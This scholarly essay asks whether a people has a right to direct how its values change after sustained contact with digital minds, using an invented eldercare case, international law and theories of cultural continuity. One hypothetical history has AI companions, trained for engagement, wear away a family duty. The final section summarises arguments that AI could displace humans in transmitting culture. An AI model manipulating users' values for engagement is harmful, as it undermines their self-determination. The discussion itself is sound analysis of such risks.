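# Who Shapes Human Values After Contact with Digital Minds: Collective Self-Determination, Corruption and Growth

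## Values, culture and contact with digital minds

A digital mind is an artificial system that thinks and that may matter morally for its own sake. The term covers everything from advanced AI programs to emulated brains, which would be working computer copies of particular human brains. Much of the philosophical writing about digital minds asks what humans would owe them. But people who spend decades among digital minds, learning from them and arguing with them, will also probably come to hold somewhat different values from their grandparents. Someone then has to judge whether the change was growth or corruption, and whether a people may protect its power to direct it.

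In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider machines that have conscious experiences and desires and can reason and decide for themselves. They worry mainly about resources, because anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly, so digital minds could soon outnumber humans and hold strong claims to a share of almost everything. But they also remark that digital minds could join society as administrators, advisers, factory workers or personal assistants, and that people might become more closely tied to them than to human strangers on the other side of the globe. Contact here means sustained interaction of this sort between a human population and digital minds, whether they serve as advisers, teachers, companions, makers of culture or fellow citizens. A childhood spent with a digital tutor would therefore count as contact, while a week of asking a machine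 for recipes would not.

Three years later, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) addressed values directly in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They write that important social values and norms "may well be fragile" in the face of amoral forces, including AI-shaped cultural dynamics and political propaganda. These forces are amoral in that they can spread an idea because it is catchy, or because some system favours it, whether or not anyone is better for holding it. They suggest that societies may therefore need to take deliberate steps to secure the conditions for "stability, reflection, and purposeful improvement". This proposition is one of many that they put forward very tentatively, and they give no argument for it. It calls for improvement as well as stability, so a people that kept its values fixed would not satisfy it. Bostrom and Shulman also list possible safeguards, such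 as limits on exposure to extremely persuasive AI, but they do not explain how to tell purposeful improvement from erosion.

### What a value is

*Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) describes two ways social scientists use the word "value". Many psychologists treat a value as part of an individual's personality: a belief about desirable ends or conduct that holds across situations, guides choices and ranks above or below other such beliefs. Many sociologists treat a value as a collective idea of the good that each person has to take into account because others expect her to follow it, whether or not she shares it.

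A society's values can differ from what its members privately value. Van de Poel borrows a case from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri in which everyone follows a norm that everyone privately dislikes. The norm survives because nobody talks about it, so nobody learns that others dislike it too. Surveys in Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, for example, show low support for female genital cutting although the practice is widespread there. If such a norm collapsed overnight, the collapse would mostly reveal what people already valued. Van de Poel suggests defining a value as a belief about what is good, and a social value as a belief about what others believe to be good.

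A culture is the practices, norms and shared meanings, including values, that a people hands from one generation to the next. Over time, new values can appear, old ones can take on new meanings, one value can gain weight against another, and the number of people who hold a value can rise or fall. A people's value trajectory is the resulting sequence of values, including the route from one set to the next, so two peoples can start and finish with the same values and still have different trajectories.

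Growth is a change in values that a people has good reason to regard as an improvement or as its own development. "Corruption" can mean either a change that makes values worse or a change that someone or something else imposes on a people, and much confusion comes from mixing up the two senses. A conqueror might force a better morality on a cruel society, which would be corruption only in the second sense. A free people might argue itself into a worse morality, which would be corruption only in the first.

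### An invented case: who houses the parents

The eldercare case is an invented example. Before contact, 80% of a people believe that adult children must house their ageing parents. This is their own conviction, not merely a response to fear of gossip. Thirty years after contact begins, 20% believe it. Every version of the case uses these figures, and only the history behind them differs.

In history (a), digital minds openly joined the public debate and gave reasons for their views, and people answered them. Newspapers, families and parliaments discussed the matter for years. Most people were eventually persuaded that the duty was unfair to those who did the caring, or that parents were owed something other than a room.

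In history (b), nobody argued about parents. Companies sold digital companions and trained them to keep users engaged. The companions were patient and always available, and they asked for nothing. An ageing father with his complaints and appointments came to feel like a burden by comparison, and after enough years of feeling this way, people stopped believing that he had a claim on them.

In history (c), digital tutors raised the young. They taught mathematics and manners well and did not attack the duty to house parents, but neither they nor anyone else passed it on. The old kept their conviction until they died, so no individual need have changed her mind. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, whom van de Poel discusses, thinks that most value change happens this way, because people form their values before adulthood and alter them little afterwards. A society therefore changes mainly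 by replacing its members. Other studies find that adults do change their values, for instance after migration or a financial crisis. Shulman and Bostrom mention filial piety, the respect and care that children owe their parents, as one of the values that human cultures routinely pass on through education, dialogue and admonishment, a transmission that stopped in history (c).

In history (d), excellent care became free. Machines looked after old people in their own homes better than most children could have, so old people no longer needed to live with a son to avoid hunger or neglect. The duty no longer served a purpose, and people gradually stopped affirming it.

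### Values, facts and circumstances

A survey answer about a duty depends on people's values, their beliefs about the facts, and the circumstances in which they would have to carry out the duty. The people in some of the four histories may therefore have changed their answers without changing their values.

Suppose that in history (a) the digital minds had shown that old people live longer and are happier in homes of their own. Someone who always wanted what was best for her parents would then switch from believing that children must house their parents to believing that they must not, without any change in her values. History (d) may involve no change of values either. If people still think that the old must be safe and well looked after, they have only dropped a custom that once served that value.

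One rough way to tell these apart is to ask what would bring the old answer back. If correcting the facts would restore it, a factual belief had changed. If it would return once free care stopped, the circumstances had changed. If neither would restore it, the values themselves have probably changed. But circumstances also shape values over time, which makes this test less reliable. After thirty years of free care, people may have lost the habit of looking after anyone, and might leave their parents without care even if the machines broke down.

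Contraception followed a path of this kind, according to Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*. By some estimates, cheap and effective methods cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from over 85% to less than 5%. At first this changed only the risks of sex outside marriage, but in time what had been shameful became widely accepted. Danaher and Sætra list six ways in which technology changes moral beliefs and practices, and several of them fit the eldercare case. Free care in history (d) adds an option and lowers a cost. The companions in history (b) are new partners in relationships, and they change what people expect of their existing relationships, much as smartphones led colleagues to expect an answer to every email. Danaher and Sætra say they describe social morality, meaning what people believe to be right and how they act on it, and pass no judgement on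 whether the moral truth ever changes, so their list can help identify which history took place but cannot be used to rank the histories.

Learning a fact and changing a value are also harder to separate than the example of the happier old people suggests. Van de Poel points out that if values are beliefs about what is good, then new information and experience may justify changing them, as with any other belief. A person who has lived apart from her parents for ten years has gained knowledge about that life, some of it moral.

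### The circularity problem

Most people living before contact with digital minds would call their descendants thirty years later ungrateful, while most of those descendants would see nothing wrong. Each group judges by its own values. The central difficulty of the subject is that when values change, so does the standard by which people judge the change.

Van de Poel distinguishes four verdicts on a change in a society's values: moral progress, moral regress, morally neutral, and too uncertain to judge. Calling a change progress or regress requires knowing which moral values are right. Philosophers who think values are objective can in principle appeal to a standard that stays fixed while people's beliefs about it change, but they still have to find out what that standard is, starting from the beliefs of a particular time and place. Other philosophers tie values to what people would want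 under ideal conditions, for example if they were fully informed or had to choose without knowing their own position in society. But as van de Poel notes, deciding which conditions are ideal is itself a value judgement. In the eldercare case, one side will say that a good judge must be free of family feeling, while the other will say that people without family feeling are the least qualified to judge.

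Bostrom and Shulman describe a person who uses technology to change her own motives, fails to foresee a drawback, and then does not want to reverse the change because her new motives make her want to keep them. If something similar can happen to a whole people, then a population's contentment thirty years after contact is weak evidence that all went well. Lock-in, a state in which values have become very hard to revise, could feel like agreement to the people living in it. But the earlier generation's objections are also weak evidence, and a people that always deferred to its starting values could never correct a mistake in them.

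It is still possible to judge a change in values, but a judge who only compares the old values with the new ones will tend to favour whichever she already holds. Most of the serious proposals are therefore attempts to find another basis for judgement, such as how the change came about.

### Evidence by proxy

No society has yet lived with digital minds for a generation, and nobody knows whether today's chatbots are digital minds. On many views, whether they matter for their own sake depends on whether they are conscious, and experts disagree about what consciousness requires. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) presents a statistical model for weighing the evidence under rival theories. Its illustrative assessments of current language models vary nearly a hundredfold, depending on which theories one trusts and how one interprets the evidence. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness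 Model* (2026) finds that the evidence is, on balance, against the chatbots of 2024 being conscious. That evidence is not decisive, and it is much weaker than the evidence against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple scripted program from the 1960s. The public is increasingly willing to speak of AI systems as if they were sentient, according to *AI and Consciousness* (2026).

Evidence about chatbots is therefore indirect evidence about digital minds. It is useful for some questions, since flattery can shift a person's opinions whether or not the flatterer feels anything. It is less useful for judging whether digital minds would count as members of the group whose values are at stake.

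South Korea offers a different kind of proxy: a real change of almost the size of the invented one, with no digital minds behind it. In 2002, as Gurín and Brandt (2024), in *Intergenerational solidarity in a developing welfare state*, report, 70% of South Koreans held the family primarily responsible for the welfare of ageing parents. By 2018 fewer than 27% did. A separate survey asked whether supporting parents is the responsibility of their children alone, and agreement fell from 52.6% in 2007 to 20.63% in 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Who Should Care for Aging Parents?*

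This resembles history (d), because the state expanded pensions throughout the period and introduced long-term care insurance in 2008, but the evidence is mixed. Gurín and Brandt say their data do not allow causal conclusions, and the steepest fall came between 2006 and 2008, when the main schemes were only just starting. By 2025 low-income households had also given up the old view to the same extent as the rest, which fits badly with a simple story in which people drop the duty once they can afford to pay someone else. The work had fallen unequally, which gives some support to history (a). At the start of the century, daughters-in-law made up more than a third of those who gave old people personal care.

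Gurín and Brandt find that children and parents kept exchanging money and practical help as the norm weakened, even though the share of older people who depend on that money shrank. By 2024, only 13.1% of Koreans aged 65 and over relied on children or relatives for their living costs (Jun, 2026, *More older Koreans cover own living costs as support from children declines*). So a norm of this kind can lose most of its support in under twenty years, and even good surveys may not show which history produced the fall.

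### What a judge has to decide

Someone asked to rule on the eldercare case would first have to decide whether a people has any right over the direction of its own values, and who belongs to that people. She would then have to decide whether the culture of year thirty is the old culture changed or a different one in its place. Next she would ask whether the change came about in an acceptable way, and what people would say about it beforehand and afterwards. She might also want to know whether a formal model can be used to define precisely what it means for an AI system to serve people whose values it is changing. She would need evidence of how much current chatbots already change what their users believe and value. If some of that influence turns out to be corrupting, does protecting a people against it also stop their values from improving? If it doesn't have to, what arrangements would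 leave the people in control of how their values change?

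## What right a people has over its own values, and who the people is

A people that objected to the way digital minds were changing its values would have to name a right that someone had violated. The nearest one in international law is the right of self-determination. Under Article 1 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), all peoples have this right, by virtue of which they "freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". The covenant on civil and political rights, which the General Assembly adopted on the same day, opens with the same article. Collective self-determination therefore means a people's control over its own political, social and cultural development, which goes beyond choosing a government. This section is about one part of that, a people's control over how its values change.

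### What the law grants

Peoples hold this right, and states bear the duties. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the civil and political covenant, gives guidance on the article in *General Comment 12* (1984). The Committee calls self-determination an essential condition for guaranteeing individual human rights, and it expects states to promote it for other peoples as well as their own. It does not define "a people".

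The General Assembly's 2007 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (United Nations, 2008) goes into more detail. Article 3 repeats the wording of the covenants. Under Article 8, Indigenous peoples have a right not to suffer forced assimilation or the destruction of their culture, and states must prevent and redress any action with the "aim or effect" of depriving them of their cultural values. The word "effect" means that this duty covers unintended losses too. Article 11 adds a right to maintain, protect and develop the past, present and future forms of their cultures, so it covers changing a culture as well as keeping one. The General Assembly proclaimed the Declaration as a standard to pursue, not as a treaty.

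These texts concern separate peoples, each with claims against states, rather than humanity as a whole. They don't mention digital minds or other non-human parties, either as holders of the right or as parties with duties. In history (b) of the eldercare case, the companies that sold companions would owe the people nothing directly under Article 1. A state would have to act against them, and the explicit duty to prevent "any action" of this kind, whoever takes it, covers only Indigenous peoples. To go beyond these texts, a judge needs the moral reasons behind the law.

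### Why control over a culture might matter

In *National Self-Determination*, Margalit and Raz (1990) base the case for self-government on what a culture does for its members. They focus on "encompassing groups", which are large groups, such as nations, tribes and some religions, whose culture shapes most areas of life and whose members belong without having to achieve anything. They argue, roughly, that a person's life goes well only if she succeeds in worthwhile goals and relationships. Culture shapes nearly all of these, from careers to marriage, so when her culture decays she has fewer and poorer options. Her self-respect also depends partly on whether others respect her group. Sometimes a group can keep its culture healthy and respected only by governing itself, and its members are well placed to judge whether that is so. Margalit and Raz conclude that it is reasonable to let the members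 decide whether the group should govern itself, even though they may decide wrongly.

Margalit and Raz are writing about whether a territory should become a state, so applying their view to control over values extends it. Their argument is also about benefits. They accept that a group whose culture rests on exploiting people may lose its claim, and that an impartial tribunal with the power to enforce its rulings would judge such cases far better than the group itself, though no such tribunal exists. That concession matters more now than it did in 1990. If a digital mind could predict better than any parliament which changes would make a people's lives go well, this reasoning would give considerable support to letting it decide.

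The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka gives culture a different role. Callan reconstructs his argument sympathetically in *Kymlicka on Cultural Rights and Liberalism*, and Cushing does so with hostility in *Reaching For My Gun*. He argues that each person should be able to choose her own idea of a good life, and to revise it if she comes to think it mistaken. To do that she needs meaningful options and some way of judging them, and she gets both from a culture with its own language and institutions. A just society must therefore make a secure culture available to everyone, as it must liberty. Majorities have one automatically, because every state has to run its schools and courts in some language and so favours some culture. Minorities may lose theirs unless they get special protection. Kymlicka wants to protect a culture's structure, not the character it happens to have at a given time.

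Callan sees a gap near the end of this argument. Individuals need some culture, but that alone does not show that each nation has a right to govern itself, since many people live contentedly among fellow citizens with whom they feel little common nationality. The eldercare case has the same gap, because the people of year thirty still have a culture to choose from, although their grandparents would not like it.

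Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, offer a reason for self-government that does not depend on its results. They imagine that a reliable deity has written an algorithm that takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws. If citizens replaced their legislature with it, the laws would improve and nobody would hold legislative power over anybody else. Lovett and Zuehl think the citizens would still lose authorship of their laws. On their view, it is good for a person's life to express her own intentions, so a career she chose is better for her in that respect than an equally good one she got by lottery.

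People can also hold intentions jointly. Two residents jointly intend to paint their house blue when each intends that they paint it together, each has a plan for his own part that fits with the other's, and each will do his part if he thinks the other will. If the house turns blue as a result, both are authors of its colour, though neither controlled it alone. Lovett and Zuehl think that citizens can author their laws in the same way. But people who have been manipulated into their convictions are in a poor position to author anything. And if a third party constantly arranged the world so that everyone's joint intentions came true, people might not count as authors of the result.

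This applies only partly to values. Hardly anyone forms an intention about what her people will believe in thirty years, and most value change is a by-product of other things people do. But a people can make the decisions that shape this change, such as what schools teach and who may sell AI companions to children.

Joint authorship also does not require humans to decide apart from digital minds. Margalit and Raz reject the claim that self-government is valuable in itself because people need to express their group membership in politics, since people can do that in a state they share with other groups. Lovett and Zuehl's view is compatible with this, because their argument gives each person a reason to want a part in the authorship but does not determine who the other authors should be.

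### Control without isolation

Young (2005), in *Self-determination as non-domination*, distinguishes two ideas of self-determination that people often confuse, non-interference and non-domination. Under non-interference, the more familiar idea, a self-determining group has a sphere over which outsiders have no authority, and it deals with them only when it chooses to. That is workable for taxes or courts. But almost any conversation with an outsider can alter what someone values, so a people that tolerated no outside interference with its values would have to cut off contact.

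Young's main objection to non-interference is that it doesn't protect groups from domination, which is what they usually want from self-determination. A powerful neighbour can dominate a weaker one without interfering, by setting the conditions under which it has to act. She argues that the United States seldom interferes in the internal workings of Mexico's government, yet American officials and private organisations constrain what Mexicans can do. Non-interference also doesn't protect people from domination by rulers or neighbours within their own group.

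Her alternative is non-domination, which means that no other party has unchecked power to interfere with a group or dictate the conditions of its choices. Outsiders can still influence the group. Each group sets its own ends, and outsiders should normally stay out of its business. But groups whose actions affect one another have to negotiate as equals in common institutions. Those institutions may step in when one group dominates another, or when some members of a group dominate the rest. Groups too poor to pursue their way of life should get support.

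The United Nations Declaration fits this second idea better than the first. Under Article 14, Indigenous peoples control their own schools while their children keep access to state education. Under Article 16, they have the right to run their own media and to have access to non-Indigenous media. Similarly, a people could let digital minds teach its children and argue in its newspapers, provided that it could still change or end the arrangement.

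### Which people?

In law, the right seems to belong to each culture separately. Patten suggests in *Populist Multiculturalism* that people share a distinct culture when they have been shaped by institutions and practices that outsiders do not share, as Catalans have been by their language, region and history. This test helps a judge identify leaders who claim to speak for a culture that does not exist. Patten also mentions small nations such as Iceland, whose citizens may feel that outsiders' decisions about media, investment and migration threaten their culture. With digital minds, one model of companion could reach every culture on Earth at once, and a small people would have little power to bargain with the companion's maker.

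Humanity as a whole would have that power, but it is doubtful that humanity is a people. It has no single culture that shapes most areas of life, and being human does not currently distinguish anyone from their neighbours, though contact with digital minds might change that. Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, argues that a people forms only when its members cooperate through political institutions and come to value doing so. By that test humanity is not yet a people but could become one. Stilz is still wary of global voting, because a person who shares power with seven billion others has almost none, and a global majority could override local priorities that matter a great deal to the people who hold them. If humanity voted on which values to protect, other humans might end up directing the values of the people in the eldercare case.

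The third candidate is a mixed society in which digital minds are members with a say. If the digital minds in history (a) count as members, the people changed its own mind; otherwise, outsiders persuaded it to.

One argument for including digital minds is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should take part in making it. Digital minds have a large stake in human values, because those values will influence how humans treat them. Stilz rejects the principle in this form. She borrows Robert Nozick's example of a woman with four suitors. The woman's choice affects all four deeply, but she owes none of them a vote. Stilz also thinks the 35,315 applicants Harvard rejected in 2016 had no claim to a say in its admissions policy. Those who make a decision must weigh the interests of everyone it affects, but this doesn't require sharing the decision with them.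 On this view, digital minds could demand just treatment from a human people without having a vote on what it teaches its young.

Margalit and Raz give a better argument for inclusion, although, like Stilz, they have only human groups in mind. They argue that people who grow up in a group and absorb its culture have much poorer chances of a rewarding life if the group refuses to accept them as members. A digital mind that had learned everything it knew from human books and conversation might be in that position. Article 33 of the Declaration lets Indigenous peoples determine their own membership. Cushing warns about such powers, pointing out that some Native American nations that once enslaved African Americans now exclude them from membership.

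### If humans become the minority

Kymlicka made his argument for minorities, and his recurring example is Indigenous Canadians. But whether a group is a minority depends on which population one counts. Patten points out that Russians are a minority in each of the Baltic states, while Estonians, Latvians and Lithuanians look like tiny minorities beside the Russians of the wider region. Humans could become a minority by headcount, or they could remain the great majority of voters while digital minds wrote most of the books, lessons and jokes. In either case, Kymlicka's reasoning would start to apply to humans once ordinary institutions no longer sustained human culture by default.

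Margalit and Raz would give outnumbered humans less, because they grant the right to decide only to a group that forms a substantial majority in some territory. Others should consider the interests of a group that is a minority everywhere, but that group has no right to decide. Young's version is more favourable to such a group, because she allows a self-governing people to live scattered among others in towns and neighbourhoods.

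Stilz imagines that in 1945 the United States had annexed its zone of occupied Germany after a referendum in which Germans and Americans voted together and the American majority prevailed. She thinks the annexation would have been illegitimate, because a majority vote can't settle a question unless there is some independent reason to count the voters as one group. By analogy, digital minds could not acquire authority over human schools by merging the two electorates and outvoting humans.

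Together, these arguments support letting different groups decide different questions. Human peoples have a good claim to keep their own institutions for decisions that form human values, as long as they treat digital minds justly. Matters that affect both humans and digital minds should go to the kind of joint body Young describes. Digital minds who shared political commitments could ask for their own institutions on the same grounds.

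### Can a group author anything?

A people has no single mind, but its members can disagree about what they owe ageing parents and still share a commitment to a way of settling the matter. In the eldercare case, they disagreed about the duty both before contact and thirty years into it. Some critics conclude that without a single mind, a people cannot be the author of its values or of anything else. Lovett and Zuehl agree that there is no separate agent called The People, but on their account joint intentions belong to individuals, who can have them even when they disagree. Stilz makes a similar point from her own job. She often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she wants them to decide together by procedures they all accept, and she would resent a dean who overruled them, even to hire the candidate she preferred.

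This reply works only where such a commitment exists, and even then a people can be more or less the author of its values. Lovett, in *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens*, discusses a common finding in political science that citizens know little about politics and let elites determine their opinions. Anyone judging life among digital minds should therefore compare it with societies as they have been, not with a society of independent thinkers that never existed.

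Cushing objects that most people experience their culture passively while a minority use it to their own advantage, and that giving cultures political standing rewards elders and encourages them to restrict the young. A right over values could easily give grandfathers a right to their daughters-in-law's care. Defenders reply that the collective right comes with individual ones. Under Article 46 of the Declaration, anyone exercising its rights must respect the human rights of all. Holder, in *Self-determination as a basic human right*, finds that an earlier draft treated collective and individual rights as necessary to each other. Kymlicka, too, would protect groups against outsiders without letting them silence their own dissenters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Culture*, many women value cultures that disadvantage them and would rather reform them from within than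 leave. These replies limit what leaders may do to members, but they do not settle who speaks for the group, so Cushing's objection still applies wherever the procedures for deciding that are poor.

He also finds it suspect to say that a group owns its culture. The defenders have a stronger answer here, because self-determination need not be a kind of ownership. Callan imagines a Canadian First Nation whose culture would probably fare worse if the nation had more power to rule itself. Its claim to that power would hardly weaken. Ireland has grown far more like England since independence than it ever was under British rule. Most Irish people are indifferent to this or approve of it, yet they are no less attached to their independence. A right to direct one's culture is therefore different from a right to keep it as it is.

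The Irish example also helps answer the objection that every culture grew through influence from other minds, a version of which the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has pressed. The objection is correct about history, and it counts heavily against a right to be free of influence but much less against non-domination. English books and habits reached Ireland before and after independence, but after independence the Irish had a parliament that could respond to them if they wished. It is harder to say whether a people could keep that ability against digital minds, which may be far quicker and more numerous than any neighbour.

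### Who could complain in the eldercare case

If the people in the eldercare case are not Indigenous, the covenants would be the only law they could rely on. Their moral complaints would depend on their history.

In history (a), those who still believe in the duty have lost an argument. Losing does not in itself wrong them, though they would have a complaint if their opponents had silenced them. Someone who took self-determination to mean non-interference, and who thought of digital minds as outsiders, could still object to their taking part at all. Young would ask whether the people had been able to set rules for the debate or exclude digital minds from it.

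In history (b), the people as a whole could complain about the companies, and about a state that failed to check them. For commercial reasons, a few firms set the conditions in which millions of people learned what to expect of one another. Unless the people had some control over those conditions, this was domination without interference, even though nobody meant to weaken the duty or forced anyone to buy a companion. The ageing parents have a separate complaint of neglect, which they could make even if the people had freely decided to abandon them. The companions, if they are minds that matter, may also have a complaint of their own, since the companies trained them for this use.

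Parents have the most obvious complaint in history (c). Article 13 of the United Nations covenant requires states to respect parents' liberty to have their children morally educated according to their own convictions. The strength of the complaint depends on who chose the tutors. If parents or elected school boards hired them and could have added the duty to the lessons, the people is itself to blame for neglecting its tradition. If a ministry or a firm imposed them, the complaint is much stronger. The young could also object, on Kymlicka's grounds, that nobody gave them the chance to consider a way of life that might have suited them.

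In history (d), someone controls the machines that provide care. If one provider could withdraw that care or change its terms at will, after families had given up their spare rooms and forgotten how to nurse anyone, the people would depend on its goodwill. They would then have a complaint about domination, even if the provider never used its power. The complaint is easy to miss at first because any family that wants to live together still can.

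## Telling a changed culture from a lost one

By year thirty of the eldercare case, most people have dropped a duty that four in five accepted before contact. Some older people would say that their culture has died, and others that it has changed, as cultures always do. A judge needs some way to decide between them, because a people cannot complain that digital minds destroyed its culture if the culture still exists, and nobody can direct the development of a culture that doesn't.

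### Why a list of traits will not do

Patten (2011), in *Rethinking Culture*, explains why essentialism fails. Essentialism identifies a culture by a set of beliefs and practices that all its members share and outsiders lack, but members of any sizeable group disagree with one another and agree about many things with foreigners. If the duty to house parents had defined the culture in the eldercare case, the 20% who rejected it before contact would never have belonged, and the culture would have ended when the duty did. Requiring members to hold only most of the defining beliefs doesn't help much, because a strict threshold excludes some insiders and a lax one admits outsiders. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz looked instead to the public meaning of a practice, which does not depend on what anyone privately believes, but people contest public meanings too. For example, neighbours may disagree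 about whether a grown man who lives with his mother is devoted or helpless.

Essentialism is also dangerous, because protecting a culture defined in this way would require imposing its traits on members who never shared them.

If a culture has no fixed list of traits, though, and can survive the loss of any belief or practice, then nothing seems to count as losing it. Protecting it would mean either keeping certain traits in place or acting without a clear idea of what is being protected. Patten calls this the dilemma of essentialism. Critics have used it against minorities who ask for cultural protection, and it would apply equally to a people that asked for protection from digital minds.

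### Structure and character

Kymlicka made an early attempt to escape the dilemma by distinguishing a culture's structure, the community itself, from its character, meaning its norms, values and institutions at a given time. His example is the Quiet Revolution of the 1950s and 1960s, when French-speaking Quebec rapidly abandoned much of its Catholic and traditional way of life. This changed the culture's character enormously but never endangered the French-Canadian community itself. Spinner-Halev (2016), in *Uncertain Theoretical Foundations of Cultural Rights*, explains that the point of protecting structure is to preserve a community's ability to control its own culture, so that change can come from inside.

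The example is persuasive, but Kymlicka doesn't explain how to identify a culture's structure except by looking at its character. He conceded that defining cultural communities was a "vexed problem". His later work refers instead to "societal cultures", which are large enough to run their own schools, economy and politics, usually in their own language. Spinner-Halev considers this sensible but less satisfying as theory, because it gives little protection to smaller groups.

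In *Culture and the Abstract Individual*, a master's thesis, Bogoros (1994) argues that Kymlicka's distinction between a culture's structure and its character cannot be sustained. Kymlicka values culture because it makes people's choices meaningful. Bogoros imagines being transported to eighteenth-century England, supposing that its culture is continuous with that of modern English-speaking Canada. She would probably have to marry and raise children, with no further education or satisfying career, and these choices would not mean to her what they meant to women of the time. If the structure is the same in both periods but the meaning differs, the meaning must come from the character. Protecting only the structure therefore fails to protect what made the culture valuable, while protecting the character prevents the culture from changing.

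This is a good objection to treating structure as the source of meaning. It does not rule out a structure, and Bogoros grants that there intuitively seems to be one. Her example also suggests where to look for it. The time traveller cannot find meaning in the choices open to her because she did not grow up among people who made them.

### The social lineage account

Patten builds his own account on upbringing. He begins by distinguishing continuity from identity. In 1800, French culture and French-Canadian culture both continued the French culture of 1600, but they were clearly different cultures, so they cannot both have been identical with the earlier one. A culture can therefore continue in more than one branch.

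Patten then considers a suggestion he finds in Kymlicka, that a culture continues when its own members choose the changes and disappears when outsiders impose them. The case of Misael, which Patten borrows from the writer John Terborgh, counts against this. Misael belongs to the Machiguenga, an Indigenous people of the Peruvian Amazon. He chooses to move his family to a river port because the school there is better. His children will have teachers, friends and eventually employers who are not Machiguenga, and they will use Spanish in daily life. If enough families do the same, Machiguenga culture will disappear through its own members' choices.

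Terborgh thought the Machiguenga were losing their culture because their children would never acquire its skills and ways of thinking. Critics answered that the Machiguenga had been changing all along, in response to the Incas, the Spanish, missionaries and oil companies. Patten agrees that the culture is being lost, but argues that this is because the Machiguenga no longer control how their children grow up.

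His social lineage account therefore defines a culture's continuity by control over socialisation, which shapes the beliefs and values of newcomers such as children and immigrants in families, schools, workplaces, government, the media and everyday speech. Members of a culture control one of these settings if they hold most of the positions of authority in it, or if most of the other participants have already had some upbringing in the culture elsewhere. They can thus control a school because of who teaches there or who attends it. A culture continues to the extent that its members keep such control, and it is lost when no group remains whose upbringing they directed.

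Patten calls the shared influences that set a culture apart from others its "formative context". He compares a culture to a species, which many biologists define by its history of breeding separately from others rather than by a list of traits. Members of a culture can turn out very differently, as siblings with the same upbringing can. Some embrace what they were taught, while others ignore it or rebel. Members' formative influences need only overlap enough to matter, and a person can belong to several cultures at once.

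On this account Quebec's culture plainly survived, because French-speaking Quebecers raised the generation that made the Quiet Revolution, and that generation raised the next. By contrast, states that took Indigenous children from their families and put them in residential schools attacked the lineage itself. People sometimes revive a culture after such a break by seeking out its remaining members or, if there are none, its language and texts.

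After contact with digital minds, a people could reject everything its grandparents believed and still have the same culture. It could also lose its culture while keeping most of the old beliefs. Suppose digital tutors directed by a foreign company raise each child separately, and faithfully teach the duty to house one's parents along with all the old songs and recipes. Thirty years later, 80% of the people still believe in the duty, but the lineage between generations has largely broken.

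The children hold their grandparents' beliefs only because the company chose to teach them, and none of their people could stop it from changing the lessons next year. Someone who cares about a people's control over its traditions can therefore consider the culture lost, and Patten's account follows this concern. Many people would find that judgment strange, and anyone who loved the songs for their own sake would have reason to be content.

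### Booth's objections

Booth (2013) argues in *Maîtres Chez Nous* that the account remains essentialist, falls short of ordinary liberal standards, and cannot support the claims of communities that a larger state absorbed against their will. Patten (2013) replies to each charge in *Cultural Preservation and Liberal Values*.

The charge of essentialism amounts to a charge of circularity, because to say that members of a culture controlled a child's upbringing, one must already know who the members are, and so what the culture is. Booth points out that religious instruction before a bar mitzvah brings a child into a tradition that everyone already regards as his. Patten answers that this confuses what causes a culture to continue with what its continuing consists in. Ideas about who is "one of us" often determine who receives an upbringing, but the upbringing itself makes someone a member.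 The children of a Somali family that moves to the United States become culturally American by going to American schools and watching American television, although nobody thought of them as American beforehand. A culture starts when some group comes under strong influences that do not reach outsiders, and a historian could, without a list of essential beliefs, establish that this happened.

This reply works well when the history is known and nobody disputes the teachers' own upbringing. It is less useful for a new kind of teacher whose membership is the point people disagree about.

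Booth also doubts that continuity of this kind is worth anything, since an authoritarian elite can control children's upbringing as effectively as anyone. Patten thinks people have ordinary reasons to want their culture to continue, though he does not claim a general right to have one's culture preserved. They may lack the language to do well in another culture, or fear discrimination there. Practices they value are more likely to survive among people with a similar upbringing, and many are attached to the culture that formed them. In his view, liberals should give people a fair opportunity to pursue these aims, but vulnerable members of the culture are owed the same opportunity, which limits what the elite may demand. Even an illiberal culture includes a language, a cuisine, everyday customs and its own dissenters, and a state can often reform the oppressive parts without absorbing the rest.

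Phillips (2017), in *What Makes Culture Special?*, finds it odd that a group's past power over its members should help qualify it for rights. She describes a miner's son who goes to university and can no longer talk easily with his parents, and emigrants whose children refuse arranged marriages. Both sets of parents suffer a real loss of control over what they pass on, but few liberals would want the state to reverse it. Phillips treats the loss of a minority culture as a special case mainly when it follows a history of dispossession or subordination. Her objection applies directly to eldercare. The fact that families trained daughters-in-law to nurse the old for twenty generations is not by itself a reason to continue the practice.

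Booth's remaining objection is that if a culture ends when its members lose control of upbringing, then the British conquest of New France in 1759 should have ended the settlers' culture, and modern Quebecers could not inherit their claims. Patten replies that Booth's idea of control is too focused on the state. The British made no whole-hearted attempt to assimilate the French-speaking inhabitants, who went on raising their children in their own language and religion. By the same reasoning, digital minds could run a country's tax office and courts without breaking its people's lineage, but the lineage could break if the people lost control of their children's upbringing, even if humans held every public office.

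### How transmission could pass out of human hands

Printing presses and cameras changed culture, but people still had to write the books, choose among them and talk about them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI is the first technology that could gradually replace human thinking in every role it plays in cultural evolution. The paper treats ideas, practices and values as variants that compete and spread. Until now these variants have needed human hosts, which has limited the harm they could do, because a culture that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. If machines could sustain an ideology by themselves, that limit would no longer hold. Keeping transmission in human hands therefore has some value as a safeguard, even for someone who doesn't care about lineage.

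Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes how smoothly such a change would go, but the routes it might take are less disputed. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, describes three. In production displacement, AI systems make stories, music, images and analysis so cheaply, and tailor them so closely to each person, that human makers lose their audience and income. In selection displacement, automated recommendation and curation determine which works and ideas reach people. In participation displacement, AI companions, therapists, mentors and debating partners replace the humans who used to help people work out what they value. Sahoo considers this last change the most profound.

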